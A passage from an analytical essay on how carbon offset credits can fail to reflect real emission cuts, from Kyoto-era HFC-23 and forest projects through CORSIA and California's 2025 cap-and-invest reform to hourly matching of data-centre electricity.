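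The European Union went further and banned firms in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013. New Zealand had introduced a similar ban a few months earlier. Demand collapsed, and most factories stopped issuing credits before they applied the revised method.

The bans kept doubtful credits out of two markets, but they also removed the factories' reason to burn the gas. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the factories would release the equivalent of about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they left the CDM and switched off their incinerators. Paying for the incinerators directly would have avoided both problems at a much lower cost. By July 2015, 19 projects had earned 540 million credits, worth $5.4 billion at $10 each, while 19 incinerators at $13.6 million each would cost about $260 million. But whoever paid for the incinerators would get no credits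 in return. In 2016, governments chose regulation instead and agreed, in the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable.

In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's paper, Calel (2011) argues that a stricter baseline doesn't address the underlying problem. Suppose a new plant would emit 100 tonnes without a filter and 10 with one, while the owner's next best investment would emit 5. The plant is profitable only with credits for the 90 tonnes that the filter removes. The board would prefer that nobody built the plant, so it announces that it won't issue credits. But once the plant exists, the board has to choose between 100 tonnes without credits and 10 with them. The owner expects the board to issue the credits and therefore builds the plant.

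This argument counts only the emissions at the plant. If a buyer in a capped country would use the 90 credits, total emissions are 100 tonnes whether or not the board issues the credits, so a board concerned with the world total would gain nothing by giving in. The CDM also excluded new HCFC-22 factories, which suggests it could sometimes stick to a refusal. Calel's point applies better to a board that wants to show results at the projects it supervises.

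### Russia, where both countries had a cap

A second Kyoto scheme, Joint Implementation, let countries with emission targets sell credits to one another. The selling country had to give up part of its emissions allowance for each credit. In theory, this keeps total emissions from rising even if a credit is false, because the selling country then has to cut a tonne somewhere else.

Russia's target was far too loose for that to work. Its industry had collapsed along with the Soviet Union, so it had many more allowances than it needed and lost nothing by giving some away. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied Russian chemical plants that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an even more potent gas. They found that the plants generated much more waste gas once they could earn credits for it.

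Yeo (2015) reports in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that one plant's SF6 generation rate rose from about 2% to 16.9%. Four Russian plants earned a total of 54 million credits. Three had safeguards against increasing generation in this way, but these were later dropped, and the fourth never had any. For 97% of Joint Implementation credits, the host country approved the project and issued the credits itself, without international oversight.

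Kollmuss, then at the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), and her co-authors estimated that the whole scheme might have raised world emissions by about 600 million tonnes. Firms in the EU's carbon market had used almost two-thirds of the credits, which may have weakened the EU's target by some 400 million tonnes. SEI's *Joint implementation undermined global climate ambition study finds* compares that amount to a third of the cuts the market required from 2013 to 2020.

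These totals depend partly on judgements about which projects would have gone ahead anyway, so they are less certain than the data on waste gas. In the same research, credits from some countries rated much higher, with 97% of Germany's meeting the standard. A cap on the seller's emissions can therefore keep total emissions from rising, but only if it is tight enough that the seller has no spare allowances to give up.

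### Which Indian wind farms needed the money?

Chemical plant projects are easy to criticize because their credits were worth so much more than they cost to earn. Wind farms were the kind of project the CDM was designed for. They have high upfront costs, and India had almost no wind power at the turn of the century, so observers expected credits to make a large difference there. Calel and colleagues chose India partly for this reason.

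They looked for pairs of wind farms built in the same state and year, one with credits and one without, rather than using the developers' financial forecasts. If the farm with credits was at least as large, as windy and as close to the grid, they concluded that it would have been more profitable. Since somebody had built the worse farm without credits, the better one probably didn't need them either.

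One such pair was in Gujarat. A 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi received credits in 2011. Ten miles away, at Surajbari, another developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm the same year without credits. The smaller farm's site would yield about 5% less power per megawatt of capacity and was three miles farther from the nearest substation.

The researchers mapped 1,346 Indian wind farms, including 476 in the CDM. They used hourly weather data to estimate how much power a standard turbine would generate at each site, so that a developer's choice of turbine didn't affect the comparison. Of the CDM farms, 257 were better on all three measures than at least one farm without credits. Those 257 farms accounted for 52% of the credits that the CDM approved for Indian wind power. The 52% is a minimum, because a CDM farm may have been profitable without credits even if there was no worse farm nearby to compare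 it with.

The researchers also compared the CDM with a lottery, drawing the same number of farms at random each year and repeating this 100,000 times. In 99.6% of the draws, the lottery gave fewer credits to farms that obviously didn't need them. The CDM did worse than chance partly because Indian officials favoured large projects in good locations. These would contribute most to national development goals, but they were also the most likely to go ahead without credits.

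The method assumes that size, wind and distance to the grid capture the important differences between farms in the same state and year. The developer at Surajbari might have had an advantage missing from the data, such as a cheap loan. The researchers checked this by comparing farms within the same village, from the same turbine manufacturer and by similar developers, and found the same result. They also looked at about 200 approved projects that they couldn't match to any farm, many of which were probably never built. If their measures were good at identifying profitable farms, few of these projects should look obviously profitable, and only 6.8% did.

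The other credits may still have made up for the loss. Some CDM farms might have trained local engineers or shown banks that wind power worked, leading to further farms without credits. To cancel the harm from the wasted credits, each remaining credit would have had to prevent 2.12 tonnes instead of one. Calel and colleagues calculated that, for this to happen, those farms would have had to bring about half of all the wind power that India built outside the CDM. They found little evidence of such large side effects.

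### How many credits represent real cuts?

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, found 14 studies that compared credited projects with a credible estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The studies covered 2,346 projects and about a fifth of all credits issued under the Kyoto schemes and the main private standards. Of the 972 million credits these projects had received, about 812 million probably didn't represent real reductions, which leaves just over 16 tonnes of real reductions for every 100 credits.

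The table's right-hand column shows the results of the break-even formula from the first section, assuming these shares are the full discount for non-additional and exaggerated credits.

| Project type | Real reduction per 100 credits | Credits needed to offset one tonne |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68 tonnes | 1.5 |
| Avoided deforestation | 25 tonnes | 4.0 |
| SF6 destruction | 16 tonnes | 6.1 |
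| Efficient cookstoves | 11 tonnes | 9.3 |
| Wind power in China | None detected | No ratio is enough |
| Forest management in the United States | None detected | No ratio is enough |

Despite their reputation, HFC-23 projects have the strongest case for being additional, meaning that they would not have happened without credits. Hardly any factory would pay for an incinerator without credits or a law requiring one, although factories did exaggerate the size of the reductions. Meters record exactly how much electricity wind farms produce, but credits bring in so little compared with electricity sales that they rarely decide whether a farm gets built.

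Cookstove projects hand out stoves that burn less wood, and most estimate the savings from surveys or laboratory tests. In a randomised trial in India, researchers gave 96 households a new stove and detected no difference in wood use between them and households that had only a traditional one. About 40% of the households with a new stove kept using the old one as well, and some may have cooked larger meals. Methods that directly meter fuel use overstate the savings much less.

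The figures in the last two rows are less certain than they look. For Chinese wind farms, the underlying study found no statistically significant evidence that the CDM had supported less profitable projects, and Probst and colleagues recorded this as zero. The study could have missed a small effect. The HFC-23 figure is also uncertain because it is based on two CDM factories with suitable periods outside crediting and on the Russian plants.

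Estimates of avoided deforestation depend on which unprotected forests researchers use for comparison. Two groups studied the same 26 projects, and one found that they had achieved 10.5% of the claimed reduction while the other found 18.5%. The choice of method changed the size of the shortfall, but both groups found a large one. These estimates don't account for fires or logging that release the carbon later.

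The overall figure of 16% covers only a fifth of carbon credits, because researchers haven't studied the rest in the same way. Probst and colleagues found no suitable studies of landfill gas projects, for example. But they regard 812 million as the minimum number of credits without a real reduction, since less rigorous research points to similar problems in many other project types.

### The defence of carbon credits

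Critics usually count the credits that exceed a project's real reduction and leave out reductions that earned no credit. Munnings and colleagues tried to count both for 12 HFC-23 factories in China and Mexico, which accounted for about 84% of the HFC-23 emissions that the CDM covered. They argue that the rules often set baselines too low. A factory's baseline used the lowest waste rate on record and stayed constant for years while demand for HCFC-22 grew. A factory that would have emitted more than its baseline destroyed the excess without payment, because the credits it received were so profitable.

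In the central case, the factories received credits for about 5,900 tonnes of HFC-23 that they wouldn't have emitted anyway, but they also destroyed about the same amount without receiving credits, so the two errors cancelled out. Later estimates also put the warming effect of HFC-23 at 14,800 times that of carbon dioxide, which means that destroying it prevented about a quarter more warming than the 11,700 credits per tonne implied.

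The net effect on emissions depends on how fast the factories would have grown without the CDM. The central case uses a growth rate that one expert suggested, 4.6% a year until 2008 and zero afterwards. With other growth rates, and with gaming anywhere from none to severe, the result ranged from an increase of 147 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to a decrease of 555 million. The paper therefore shows that strict baselines can make up for a good deal of gaming, but it doesn't show that they did. It also warns that this may not apply to other projects. A wind farm with a thin profit margin can't afford to go without credit for half its reductions, so a very low baseline would keep it out of the CDM.

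Some later rules address the failures directly. A newer CDM method for nitrous oxide from nitric acid plants probably credits less than the real reduction. Verra and Gold Standard, the two best-known private standards, stopped accepting wind farms in most countries. Excluding a whole type of project is crude, but it doesn't require an auditor to judge a developer's motives. It works less well if developers can register the same project under another standard, and Probst and colleagues note that the newer Global Carbon Council standard still accepted wind power.

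Article 6.4 of the 2015 Paris Agreement replaced the CDM with a new mechanism. A UN supervisory body approves the methods, and baselines must be below business as usual and become stricter over time. At least 2% of the credits are cancelled when the UN issues them, and another 5% go to a fund that helps poor countries adapt to climate change. The fund can sell its share, so for every 100 tonnes of claimed reductions, buyers can still emit up to 98. Cancellation alone therefore prevents a rise in total emissions only if at least 98% of the claimed reductions are real, so nearly all of the protection has to come from the baselines and the additionality tests.

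A larger change is that nearly every country now has its own climate target. When a government authorises a credit for use by another country or an airline, it must add the tonne back to its own emissions account. If Ghana sells a credit to Switzerland, for instance, only Switzerland can count the reduction towards its target. The rule also gives the seller's government a reason to refuse weak projects, because it will have to replace any false reduction with a real one. But Joint Implementation had the same safeguard, which failed in Russia because Russia's target was loose. Many countries' targets under the Paris Agreement may also be easy to meet, since each government sets its own.

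Governments agreed in 2021 to admit some older CDM credits under the new rules, an estimated 3 billion tonnes' worth according to Calel and colleagues. The economics site VoxDev argues that Article 6 and the new carbon markets in China and India allow offset trading under rules similar to the CDM's and risk repeating its problems. The studies that Probst and colleagues reviewed covered older schemes, so they can't show whether the stricter baselines work.

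### CORSIA's baseline and an airline's bill

CORSIA, which requires airlines to offset emissions above a baseline, relies on such credits more heavily than any other scheme above. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, adopted it in 2016.

The original baseline was the average of 2019 and 2020 emissions, but the pandemic grounded most flights in 2020. If covered emissions were 100 units in 2019 and 40 in 2020, for example, the baseline would have fallen to 70, and airlines would have owed credits for returning to their 2019 emissions. ICAO switched to 2019 alone for the first three years, 2021 to 2023. Emissions stayed below that level, so no airline had to offset anything. In 2022, ICAO set the baseline for 2024 to 2035 at 85% of 2019 emissions, which was stricter than the temporary rule but probably looser than the original formula would have been.

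An airline's obligation depends on the growth of the whole sector. Each year, ICAO calculates a growth factor:

growth factor = (covered emissions this year − baseline) ÷ covered emissions this year

Each airline multiplies its own covered emissions by this factor. Suppose covered flights emitted 100 units in 2019 and emit 102 this year. The baseline is 85, so the factor is 17 ÷ 102, or one-sixth. An airline that emits 3 million tonnes on covered routes owes 500,000 credits. If it has bought sustainable fuel that qualifies for a reduction of 30,000 tonnes, it owes 470,000. At a hypothetical price of $20 each, those credits cost $9.4 million.

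The airline owes this amount whether its own emissions have doubled or halved since 2019. This means new airlines don't need their own baseline, but it also weakens the incentive to save fuel. Emitting one more tonne adds only one-sixth of a credit, or about $3.30, to the airline's bill. From 2033, 15% of the calculation will depend on each airline's own growth, which will strengthen the incentive for airlines that are expanding.

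ICAO's council approves crediting programmes, such as Verra and Gold Standard, rather than assessing each project, and limits which of their credits airlines may use. For 2024 to 2026, the reductions must date from 2021 or later, and the host government must sign a letter in which it authorises the sale and promises not to count the reduction towards its own target.

These letters can limit supply even when there are plenty of projects. A government that signs one gives up a tonne it might need later, so it has reason to wait or to ask for a share of the money. Guyana provided the first credits for this phase in 2024, in return for keeping its forest standing, so their value depends on forecasts of clearing like those described in the previous section. Airlines don't have to surrender credits for 2024 to 2026 until the end of January 2028, so the price during 2026 depends partly on how many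 letters buyers expect governments to sign by then. For the airline in the example, each $10 change in the price raises or lowers the bill by $4.7 million.

A low credit price would save airlines money, but it wouldn't show that the reductions were real. If every credit is real, the sector in the example emits 102 units, pays for cuts of 17 elsewhere and ends up at 85. If only 68% of the credits are real, as Probst and colleagues found for HFC-23, net emissions are about 90. At their overall figure of 16%, net emissions are about 99, almost the same as in 2019, even though every airline has met its obligation in full. CORSIA's eligibility rules exclude many of the older projects behind that figure, so a larger share of its credits may be real. But the scheme sets no limit on what aircraft emit, so it relies entirely on the credits to hold down the total.

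## California's carbon cap and the offsets inside it

California's carbon market, unlike CORSIA, limits emissions directly. The state issues fewer allowances each year, and power stations, refineries, fuel suppliers and electricity importers must surrender one for each tonne of greenhouse gas they are responsible for. The cap covers about 80% of the state's emissions, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Updated Informative Digest*. In place of some allowances, firms may surrender a limited number of offset credits from projects outside the cap, most of them in forests.

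Offset credits accepted on top of a cap let covered firms emit more than the cap allows, so the cap limits net emissions only if the credits represent real reductions elsewhere.

### How many credits a firm may use

The California Legislature's *AB 1207* (2025) lets a firm cover up to 4% of its emissions with offset credits from 2021 to 2025, and up to 6% from 2026 to 2045. No more than half of the credits may come from projects without "direct environmental benefits in the state", meaning less air pollution in California or less pollution that could harm its waters. From 2026, a refinery that emits 1 million tonnes a year can therefore use up to 60,000 credits for that year's emissions, but the projects that benefit California may be too far away to help the refinery's neighbours.

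Firms can use offset credits for up to 6% of their emissions, so 100 allowances could support about 106.4 tonnes if every firm used its full 6%. If half of those credits were false, net emissions would be about 103.2 tonnes. Under a growth-only rule, false credits can cover all the emissions of every new plant.

### Forests that beat the average

Under the main forest rules, the state compares the carbon in an owner's forest with a regional average and gives the owner credits for the carbon above it. The owner doesn't have to say what they would have done without credits, but the implied baseline is that they would have logged the forest down to roughly the average.

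One average can cover very different forests. Suppose half of a region is wet coastal forest with 200 tonnes of carbon per acre and half is dry pine with 100, so the average is 150. Adverse selection arises again because the owner of an ordinary coastal forest can claim 50 credits per acre without growing any extra trees, while the owner of an ordinary pine forest gets none and stays out.

In *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, Badgley, Freeman, Hamman and colleagues (2022) measured the effect by digitising the projects' records and using forest inventory data to compare each project with forests of similar tree species. Under this method, the coastal forest in the example above would be compared with 200 tonnes per acre and receive no credits. They estimated that the state had issued 30.0 million too many credits (90% confidence interval 20.5 to 38.6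 million), or about 29% of those they analysed.

This correction changes only the comparison group. An owner who never intended to log can still earn credits if their forest holds more carbon than similar forests, so the share of non-additional credits may be higher. The review by Probst and colleagues in the previous section found no detectable emissions reduction from forest management projects in the United States.

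Broad averages prevent developers from inventing their own baselines, and each rests on more sample plots than an average for a narrower forest type would. The California Air Resources Board has stood by its credits, and its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2026) describes them as "verified" reductions or removals under six approved protocols. But verification doesn't address the researchers' objection. Even if a verifier confirms that the coastal forest holds 200 tonnes per acre and that the owner subtracted the official 150, the 50 credits will still be false.

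*Cap and trade offsets at a crossroads in California's climate policy*, a 2021 CalMatters commentary, objected that most members of the task force advising the Board on offsets had a professional or financial interest in offsetting. Members from environmental justice groups and other non-profit organisations had resigned, partly because of these interests.

### Insurance against fire

A forest credit also depends on the trees surviving. California's rules aim to keep the carbon stored for 100 years. If an owner logs the forest, the owner must replace the lost credits. A shared "buffer pool" covers losses from fire, drought and disease. Each project contributes a share of its credits based on its risks and sells the rest. When a fire releases 20 tonnes of credited carbon, the state cancels 20 credits from the pool, and the credits that firms have already bought remain valid.

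Like any insurance fund, the pool needs enough contributions to cover its losses, in this case over a whole century. Suppose projects contribute 4 of every 100 credits for fire risk, and fires release 0.4% of the credited carbon each year. Those contributions would run out after ten years, with 90 years of risk remaining.

The real pool may be in a similar position. *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* reports that wildfires used up nearly a fifth of the pool in less than a decade. Those losses equaled at least 95% of what projects had contributed to cover 100 years of fire losses. A single disease, sudden oak death, could use up everything the pool held for disease and insects.

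A pool that runs short on credits for one risk can still cover losses with credits set aside for other risks, and new projects keep adding credits. A few bad fire years also can't establish the average loss over a century. But a warmer, drier climate makes it unlikely that the early losses were only bad luck. The pool consists of forest credits, so over-crediting weakens the insurance. If 29% of the pool's credits are false, cancelling 20 of them makes up for only about 14 tonnes.

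### Timber from the next forest

When a landowner cuts fewer trees, sawmills may buy timber from somebody else. The California Air Resources Board calls this leakage and deducts credits for it. The board assumes that other forests will replace about 20% of the lost harvest. Barbara Haya of the University of California, Berkeley, who also worked on the study of over-crediting, argues that published research supports a figure closer to 80%. She also criticises the timing of the deduction, which the board spreads over 100 years although a landowner can receive most of the credits at the start.

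Suppose an owner earns 100 credits in the first year for leaving timber standing. At 80% leakage, the real reduction is 20 tonnes. The state will eventually deduct 20 credits, but only 0.2 credits a year. After the first year, the owner has 99.8 credits for a reduction of 20 tonnes.

The right leakage rate is uncertain because it depends on how timber buyers and rival landowners respond to higher prices, and nobody can identify which logs cut elsewhere replace timber that an offset project left standing. The timing of the deduction is easier to judge. If sawmills replace the timber soon after the owner stops cutting, the deduction comes decades too late, even if 20% is the right rate.

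### Clean power on paper

Leakage can also happen without offset credits. California buys a lot of electricity from other states, where power stations are outside its cap. To stop utilities from importing coal power to avoid the cap, the state makes importers surrender allowances for the emissions from generating the electricity they bring in.

But an importer can reduce its bill by changing contracts. Suppose a Californian utility buys the output of an out-of-state coal plant that emits 100 tonnes, while a utility in Arizona buys the same amount of power from a dam. The two swap contracts. California now counts the imported power as emission-free, and Arizona's customers get the coal power. Both plants run as before, so the swap itself doesn't change total emissions. But the Californian utility now has 100 spare allowances. If it sells them to a refinery that emits another 100 tonnes, total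 emissions rise by 100 tonnes while California's accounts show emissions within the cap.

Regulators call this "resource shuffling". California prohibits it, but utilities change suppliers for many ordinary reasons, and the rules have to permit those changes. As with additionality, the regulator has to judge why a company did something.

Importers have also been able to reduce the emissions they must cover by paying for renewable power in another state without bringing it to California. The California Air Resources Board's *Notice of Public Availability of Modified Text* (2026) restricts this deduction to the oldest class of renewable contracts after 2026, four years sooner than the Board first proposed. This closes one way to claim reductions that exist only on paper, but ordinary contract swaps remain hard to detect.

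### The 2025 reform

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1207 on 19 September 2025. It extends the carbon market to 2045 and renames it "Cap-and-Invest". It also requires the state to retire one allowance from the next year's budget for each offset credit firms used in the prior year. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overview of New Updates to Cap And Invest* (2026) notes that people often call this placing offsets "under the cap".

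The table compares the two designs for a budget of 100 allowances and 5 credits. Net emissions are the covered firms' emissions minus the real reductions outside the cap.

| | Credits on top of the cap | Credits under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Allowances left after the withdrawal | 100 | 95 |
| Offset credits used | 5 | 5 |
| Most that covered firms can emit | 105 | 100 |
| Net emissions if all 5 credits are real | 100 | 95 |
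| Net emissions if 3 are real | 102 | 97 |
| Net emissions if none are real | 105 | 100 |

Under the new design, a bad credit no longer raises covered emissions. If the credited forest burns down and the buffer pool is empty, net emissions go back to 100 instead of rising to 105. A good credit now takes net emissions below the cap.

Under the California Air Resources Board's *California Cap on Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Market-Based Compliance Mechanisms Regulation* (2026), which took effect on 1 September 2026, the Board withdraws allowances in two steps. First, it sets allowances aside each year on the assumption that firms will use as many credits as the limit permits. It will first do this by 31 December 2027, from the 2028 budget. Second, after each multi-year compliance period, it counts the credits firms used, retires that many allowances and returns the surplus to auction over the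 next three years. The first retirement is due by 31 December 2029. For example, if the Board sets aside 6 allowances and firms use 5 credits, it retires 5 allowances and auctions the sixth.

The California Air Resources Board must now withdraw one allowance for each offset credit, with two exceptions. It doesn't have to withdraw an allowance for a credit that it later invalidates, which makes sense because somebody then has to replace that credit. It also doesn't withdraw allowances for credits used for emissions before 2026, although the withdrawal clause in AB 1207 has no such exception. Firms must settle most of their 2024 to 2026 emissions by November 2027, so the credits they use then for 2024 and 2025 will still allow emissions above the cap. The reform also doesn't correct for the false forest credits that firms used in earlier years.

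The Board maintains that it had already allowed for offsets before the reform. It had moved allowances from the annual budgets into a reserve, assuming that firms would use the maximum number of credits. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature instead describes the bill as moving offsets from outside the cap to under it. The two accounts differ because firms can buy allowances from the reserve once prices reach a set level, whereas retired allowances can never be used. Firms hadn't needed any reserve sales by January 2026, so the Board's method had kept those allowances out of use. But the reserve would have released them when allowances became scarce, which is when an extra allowance is most likely to lead to an extra tonne of emissions.

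### The price of placing offsets under the cap

If credits are added on top of a cap of 100 units, using 5 of them raises the supply to 105 and lowers the allowance price for every firm. If they count toward the cap instead, the supply stays at 100 however many credits are used, so a firm that buys a cheap credit still saves money but doesn't lower the allowance price for the others.

The state also loses revenue when firms use offsets. Allowances sold for $32.48 at the August 2026 auction, according to an article by the law firm Jones Day on Mondaq. If a firm instead buys an offset credit for, say, $20, it saves $12.48 and the landowner receives $20, but the state has one fewer allowance to auction and forgoes $32.48. The public has in effect paid that amount for an extra tonne of reduction if the credit is real, or for nothing if it is false. The reform protects the cap from bad credits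 but leaves the state with a financial reason to care about their quality.

Setting allowances aside in advance may raise their price further. Meng (2026), in *Alternative Implementation for Offsets Under the Cap*, points out that firms have historically used fewer credits than the limit allows. Under a cap of 100, if the Board holds back 6 allowances and firms use only 3 credits, they have 97 units until the Board returns the other 3 allowances. This shortage raises the allowance price, which pushes firms to buy more credits. Meng proposed cutting allowances only after firms had used the credits, and spreading the cut over the next compliance period. For example, if firms used 100 credits in 2027 and 2028, the state would issue 50 fewer allowances in each of 2029 and 2030.

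Meng's method follows actual use more closely, but covered emissions could exceed the cap for a year or two before the cut. The Board chose its own method to avoid sudden drops in auction sales every few years, and it expects the total number of retired allowances to be the same as under yearly withdrawals.

The companion law, SB 840, addresses credit quality by requiring the Board to evaluate the offset programme by the end of 2026 and update all its existing protocols, according to ICAP, a forum for governments with carbon markets. When the Board adopted the new market rules in May, it said it would hold a workshop that summer to begin the updates (California Air Resources Board, *CARB adopts updates to California's Cap-and Invest Program to support affordability*, 2026). Better comparison groups for forests would still be worthwhile, because under the new design only credits for real reductions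 bring net emissions below the cap.

### Other ways around the cap

Emissions can still exceed the cap if allowances become very expensive. Once the reserve is empty, the state must sell firms as many extra tonnes as they need at a fixed ceiling price. The money from these sales previously had to pay for equal or greater emission reductions. Latham & Watkins' *California Cap-and-Trade Reauthorization* explains that AB 1207 sends it to a fund for household energy costs instead. Firms haven't yet needed to buy at the ceiling. If they do, each extra tonne sold will add to emissions without even a doubtful credit to set against it. Withdrawing allowances for offsets makes these sales somewhat more likely.

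The Board also cut the 2027 to 2030 budgets by about 118 million allowances, then created a separate pool of 118.3 million for factories and refineries that invest in reducing their emissions. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Comments on 15-day Amendments to Proposed Cap-and-Invest Regulations* (2026) objected that these new allowances are above the cap and cancel out the cut. If covered emissions were 250 million tonnes a year, firms could use at most 15 million offset credits a year, so the pool would equal almost eight years of withdrawals at that rate.

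The Board replies that it will release the allowances only between 2028 and 2035, and only to firms that show they are investing. It argues that the allowances will keep industry from moving to places with weaker rules, which would be another form of leakage. Staff must also propose a way to recover allowances from firms that don't deliver the promised cuts. Communities for a Better Environment, which brought the earlier complaint about tanker vapours in Los Angeles, sued over the amendments in July 2026. It argued that the Board hadn't properly reviewed the environmental effects of late changes such as this one.

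Firms can also save unused allowances for later years. Cullenward (2026), a co-author of the study of forest over-crediting, puts these savings at about 379 million allowances in December 2024, more than three times the cut to the 2027 to 2030 budgets. While the savings last, retiring an allowance may have little immediate effect on emissions, because firms can use a saved one instead. The effect comes later, when the savings run out. That should happen sooner under the amended budgets, which provide about 2.1 billion allowances for 2027 to 2045 instead of 3.1 billion.

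California's market has been linked with Québec's since 2014, so firms in either place can use the other's allowances and offset credits. On 25 June 2026, both governments signed an agreement to add Washington State. They aim to do so in 2027, but each still has legal steps to complete, and some market observers expect a start as late as early 2028. A larger market gives firms more cheap reductions to choose from, but it makes each cap depend on the other governments' rules. If a firm in one jurisdiction uses a false credit and its government doesn't withdraw an allowance, the firm can sell the allowance it saved to a Californian refinery, and emissions across the linked market rise by a tonne.

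## Credits and permits for the electricity that AI uses

Large AI companies already buy something like an offset credit for the electricity in their data centres. A wind or solar farm can receive a certificate for each megawatt-hour (MWh) it generates, which the owner can sell separately from the power. A company that draws 1,000 MWh from a grid full of gas-fired plants can buy 1,000 certificates and report that it used clean power. It can also sign a power purchase agreement, a contract to buy a plant's output for many years, often before the plant is built.

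An offset credit is supposed to represent a cut below a baseline, while a certificate only records that a plant generated power. A certificate therefore has no baseline to inflate, but nobody checks whether buying it changed anything. If a dam built in 1960 sells its certificates to a data centre, the dam generates as much as before, and some other plant, often one that burns gas, has to generate more to supply the data centre. Certificates also apply only to purchased electricity, so they don't cover on-site generators, whose smog-forming emissions fall under the air permits described earlier.

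### Two figures for the same electricity

Thousands of companies use the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's accounting rules, which require two figures for emissions from purchased electricity, known as "Scope 2" (GHG Protocol, *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary*, 2026). The location-based figure is the company's consumption multiplied by the local grid's average emissions per unit of electricity. The market-based figure is based on the company's contracts, so electricity matched with wind or solar certificates counts as zero.

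Location-based and market-based figures can differ widely. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on Alphabet, Google's parent company, gives the company's 2025 Scope 2 emissions as 15.1 million tonnes by the location-based method and 2.8 million by the market-based method, which is about 81% lower.

Neither figure measures how much the company's demand increased emissions, and GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Technical Working Group Progress Update* acknowledges that such totals don't directly represent changes in atmospheric emissions. Suppose half of a grid's power comes from dams and half from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes per MWh, so the average is 0.2 tonnes. If the dams are already running at full capacity, gas plants must supply any new data centre, which therefore adds 0.4 tonnes for every MWh it uses. The location-based figure shows half of that increase, and the market-based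 figure may show none.

### Matching by the year or by the hour

Under annual matching, a company compares its total consumption over a year with its total certificates. Under hourly matching, it needs a certificate from the same hour for each MWh it uses.

Suppose a data centre runs constantly at 100 megawatts, using 2,400 MWh a day. Gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes per MWh supply any extra demand. The company buys certificates from a solar farm that generates 300 megawatts for eight hours a day. The farm also produces 2,400 MWh a day, but it covers the data centre for only eight hours out of 24. The table compares this purchase with some alternatives, ignoring energy lost in the battery.

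| What the company buys | Matched over the day | Matched hour by hour | Change in daily emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | +960 tonnes |
| Certificates from an existing solar farm | 100% | 33% | +960 tonnes |
| A new solar farm, where gas plants still run at midday | 100% | 33% | 0 |
| A new solar farm, where the grid already wastes solar power at midday | 100% | 33% | +640 tonnes |
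| Hourly certificates from an existing dam | 100% | 100% | +960 tonnes |
| A new solar farm with a battery in the same grid | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Annual matching can work when the farm's midday surplus replaces gas power, as in the third row, because this makes up for the gas that the data centre uses at night. But as a grid adds solar farms, it eventually has more midday power than it can use. Another farm then replaces no gas power, while the data centre still needs 1,600 MWh from gas after dark. Hourly matching solves this timing problem because the company has to pay for clean power at night.

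The dam in the fifth row supplies clean power on the right grid at every hour, but emissions still rise by the full 960 tonnes because other customers now get the gas power. California calls this contract swap resource shuffling. To address additionality, the rule must also require the power to come from newly built plants.

The third condition is that the plant be in the same grid. For carbon dioxide, the test is whether the plant's power can reach the data centre. If the lines between two regions are full, a solar farm in one can't replace gas power in the other. But a distant plant may avoid more carbon dioxide than a local one. A solar farm that replaces coal power at 0.9 tonnes per MWh avoids 2,160 tonnes a day, more than twice what the data centre adds.

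Even a new plant may not be additional. Somebody might have built it anyway, as with the Indian wind farms. The AI company may also have outbid another buyer. In Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*, a former executive at the energy company Schneider Electric says that fewer businesses signed wind and solar contracts in 2026, partly because demand from data-centre companies had pushed up prices. If a supermarket chain would otherwise have financed the same solar farm, the AI company's contract adds no clean power.

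### What hourly matching achieves and costs

Researchers have used models of whole electricity systems to estimate how hourly matching affects emissions. *On the means, costs, and system-level impacts of 24/7 carbon-free energy procurement* (2024) concludes that hourly matching can eliminate a buyer's own carbon footprint and reduce emissions across the system. This held in different places and as grids became cleaner. Part of the benefit comes from early demand for advanced technologies, because a company that needs carbon-free power on windless nights will pay for sources that cheaper forms of matching don't require.

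The researchers discussed the work with Jesse Jenkins and the ZERO Lab, Princeton University's energy modelling group. One of the researchers, Iegor Riepin, received a research grant from Google, which has its own hourly matching goal. The model covers companies that keep a commitment to hourly matching, so it can't show how many would make that commitment if it became the only way to claim clean power.

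Cost is the main obstacle to hourly matching. In the example, the battery has to store 1,600 MWh every day, and over a real year it would also have to cover cloudy weeks. Nellissery and Todea (2026), in *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback*, report an estimate that hourly matching would raise the cost of power purchase agreements by 98 to 139%, depending on the sector. A contract at $50 per MWh would then cost about $99 to $120. They write for a Canadian organisation that represents clean-power buyers, who would pay the extra cost. Their analysis also found that annual matching already covers about 40% of hours and that each further increase costs more, so they suggest interim targets between 40 and 100%.

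If hourly matching doubles the price of clean power, a company with a fixed budget can buy only half as much. That could halve the reduction in emissions in a grid where gas plants still run at midday. But hourly matching is worth the extra cost in a grid that already wastes midday solar power, because the cheaper contracts would not have reduced emissions there.

### The dispute over the accounting rules

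In October 2025, the GHG Protocol proposed requiring hourly matching for large organisations that claim clean power in their market-based emissions figure. According to Linklaters' *GHG Protocol consults on changes to Scope 2 emissions reporting*, each certificate would have to come from the same hour as the electricity use it covers. The power would also have to be deliverable, which a company could show with transmission capacity between neighbouring grids or a contract for physical delivery. Smaller organisations could keep annual matching, and a "legacy clause" would protect existing long-term contracts.

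The proposal covered timing and location but didn't require certificates to come from newly built plants. Some respondents asked for that requirement, because without it a company could meet the new rules with certificates from an old dam.

The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses, about 62% of them from companies, industry groups and consultants. Trellis reports that only 22% of respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching. Opponents mainly worried that it would discourage companies from buying clean energy and that the data would be hard to manage and audit. Many also wanted it to be optional. Some argued that the market-based figure records what a company buys, so it needs no physical link to the power the company uses.

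Gavin McCormick of the non-profit WattTime wants a third approach that is cheap and effective. Companies could report the emissions they avoid by financing clean power on coal-heavy grids, even where they have no operations. This would reward distant solar farms that replace coal, but it would also bring back the baseline and the temptation to inflate it.

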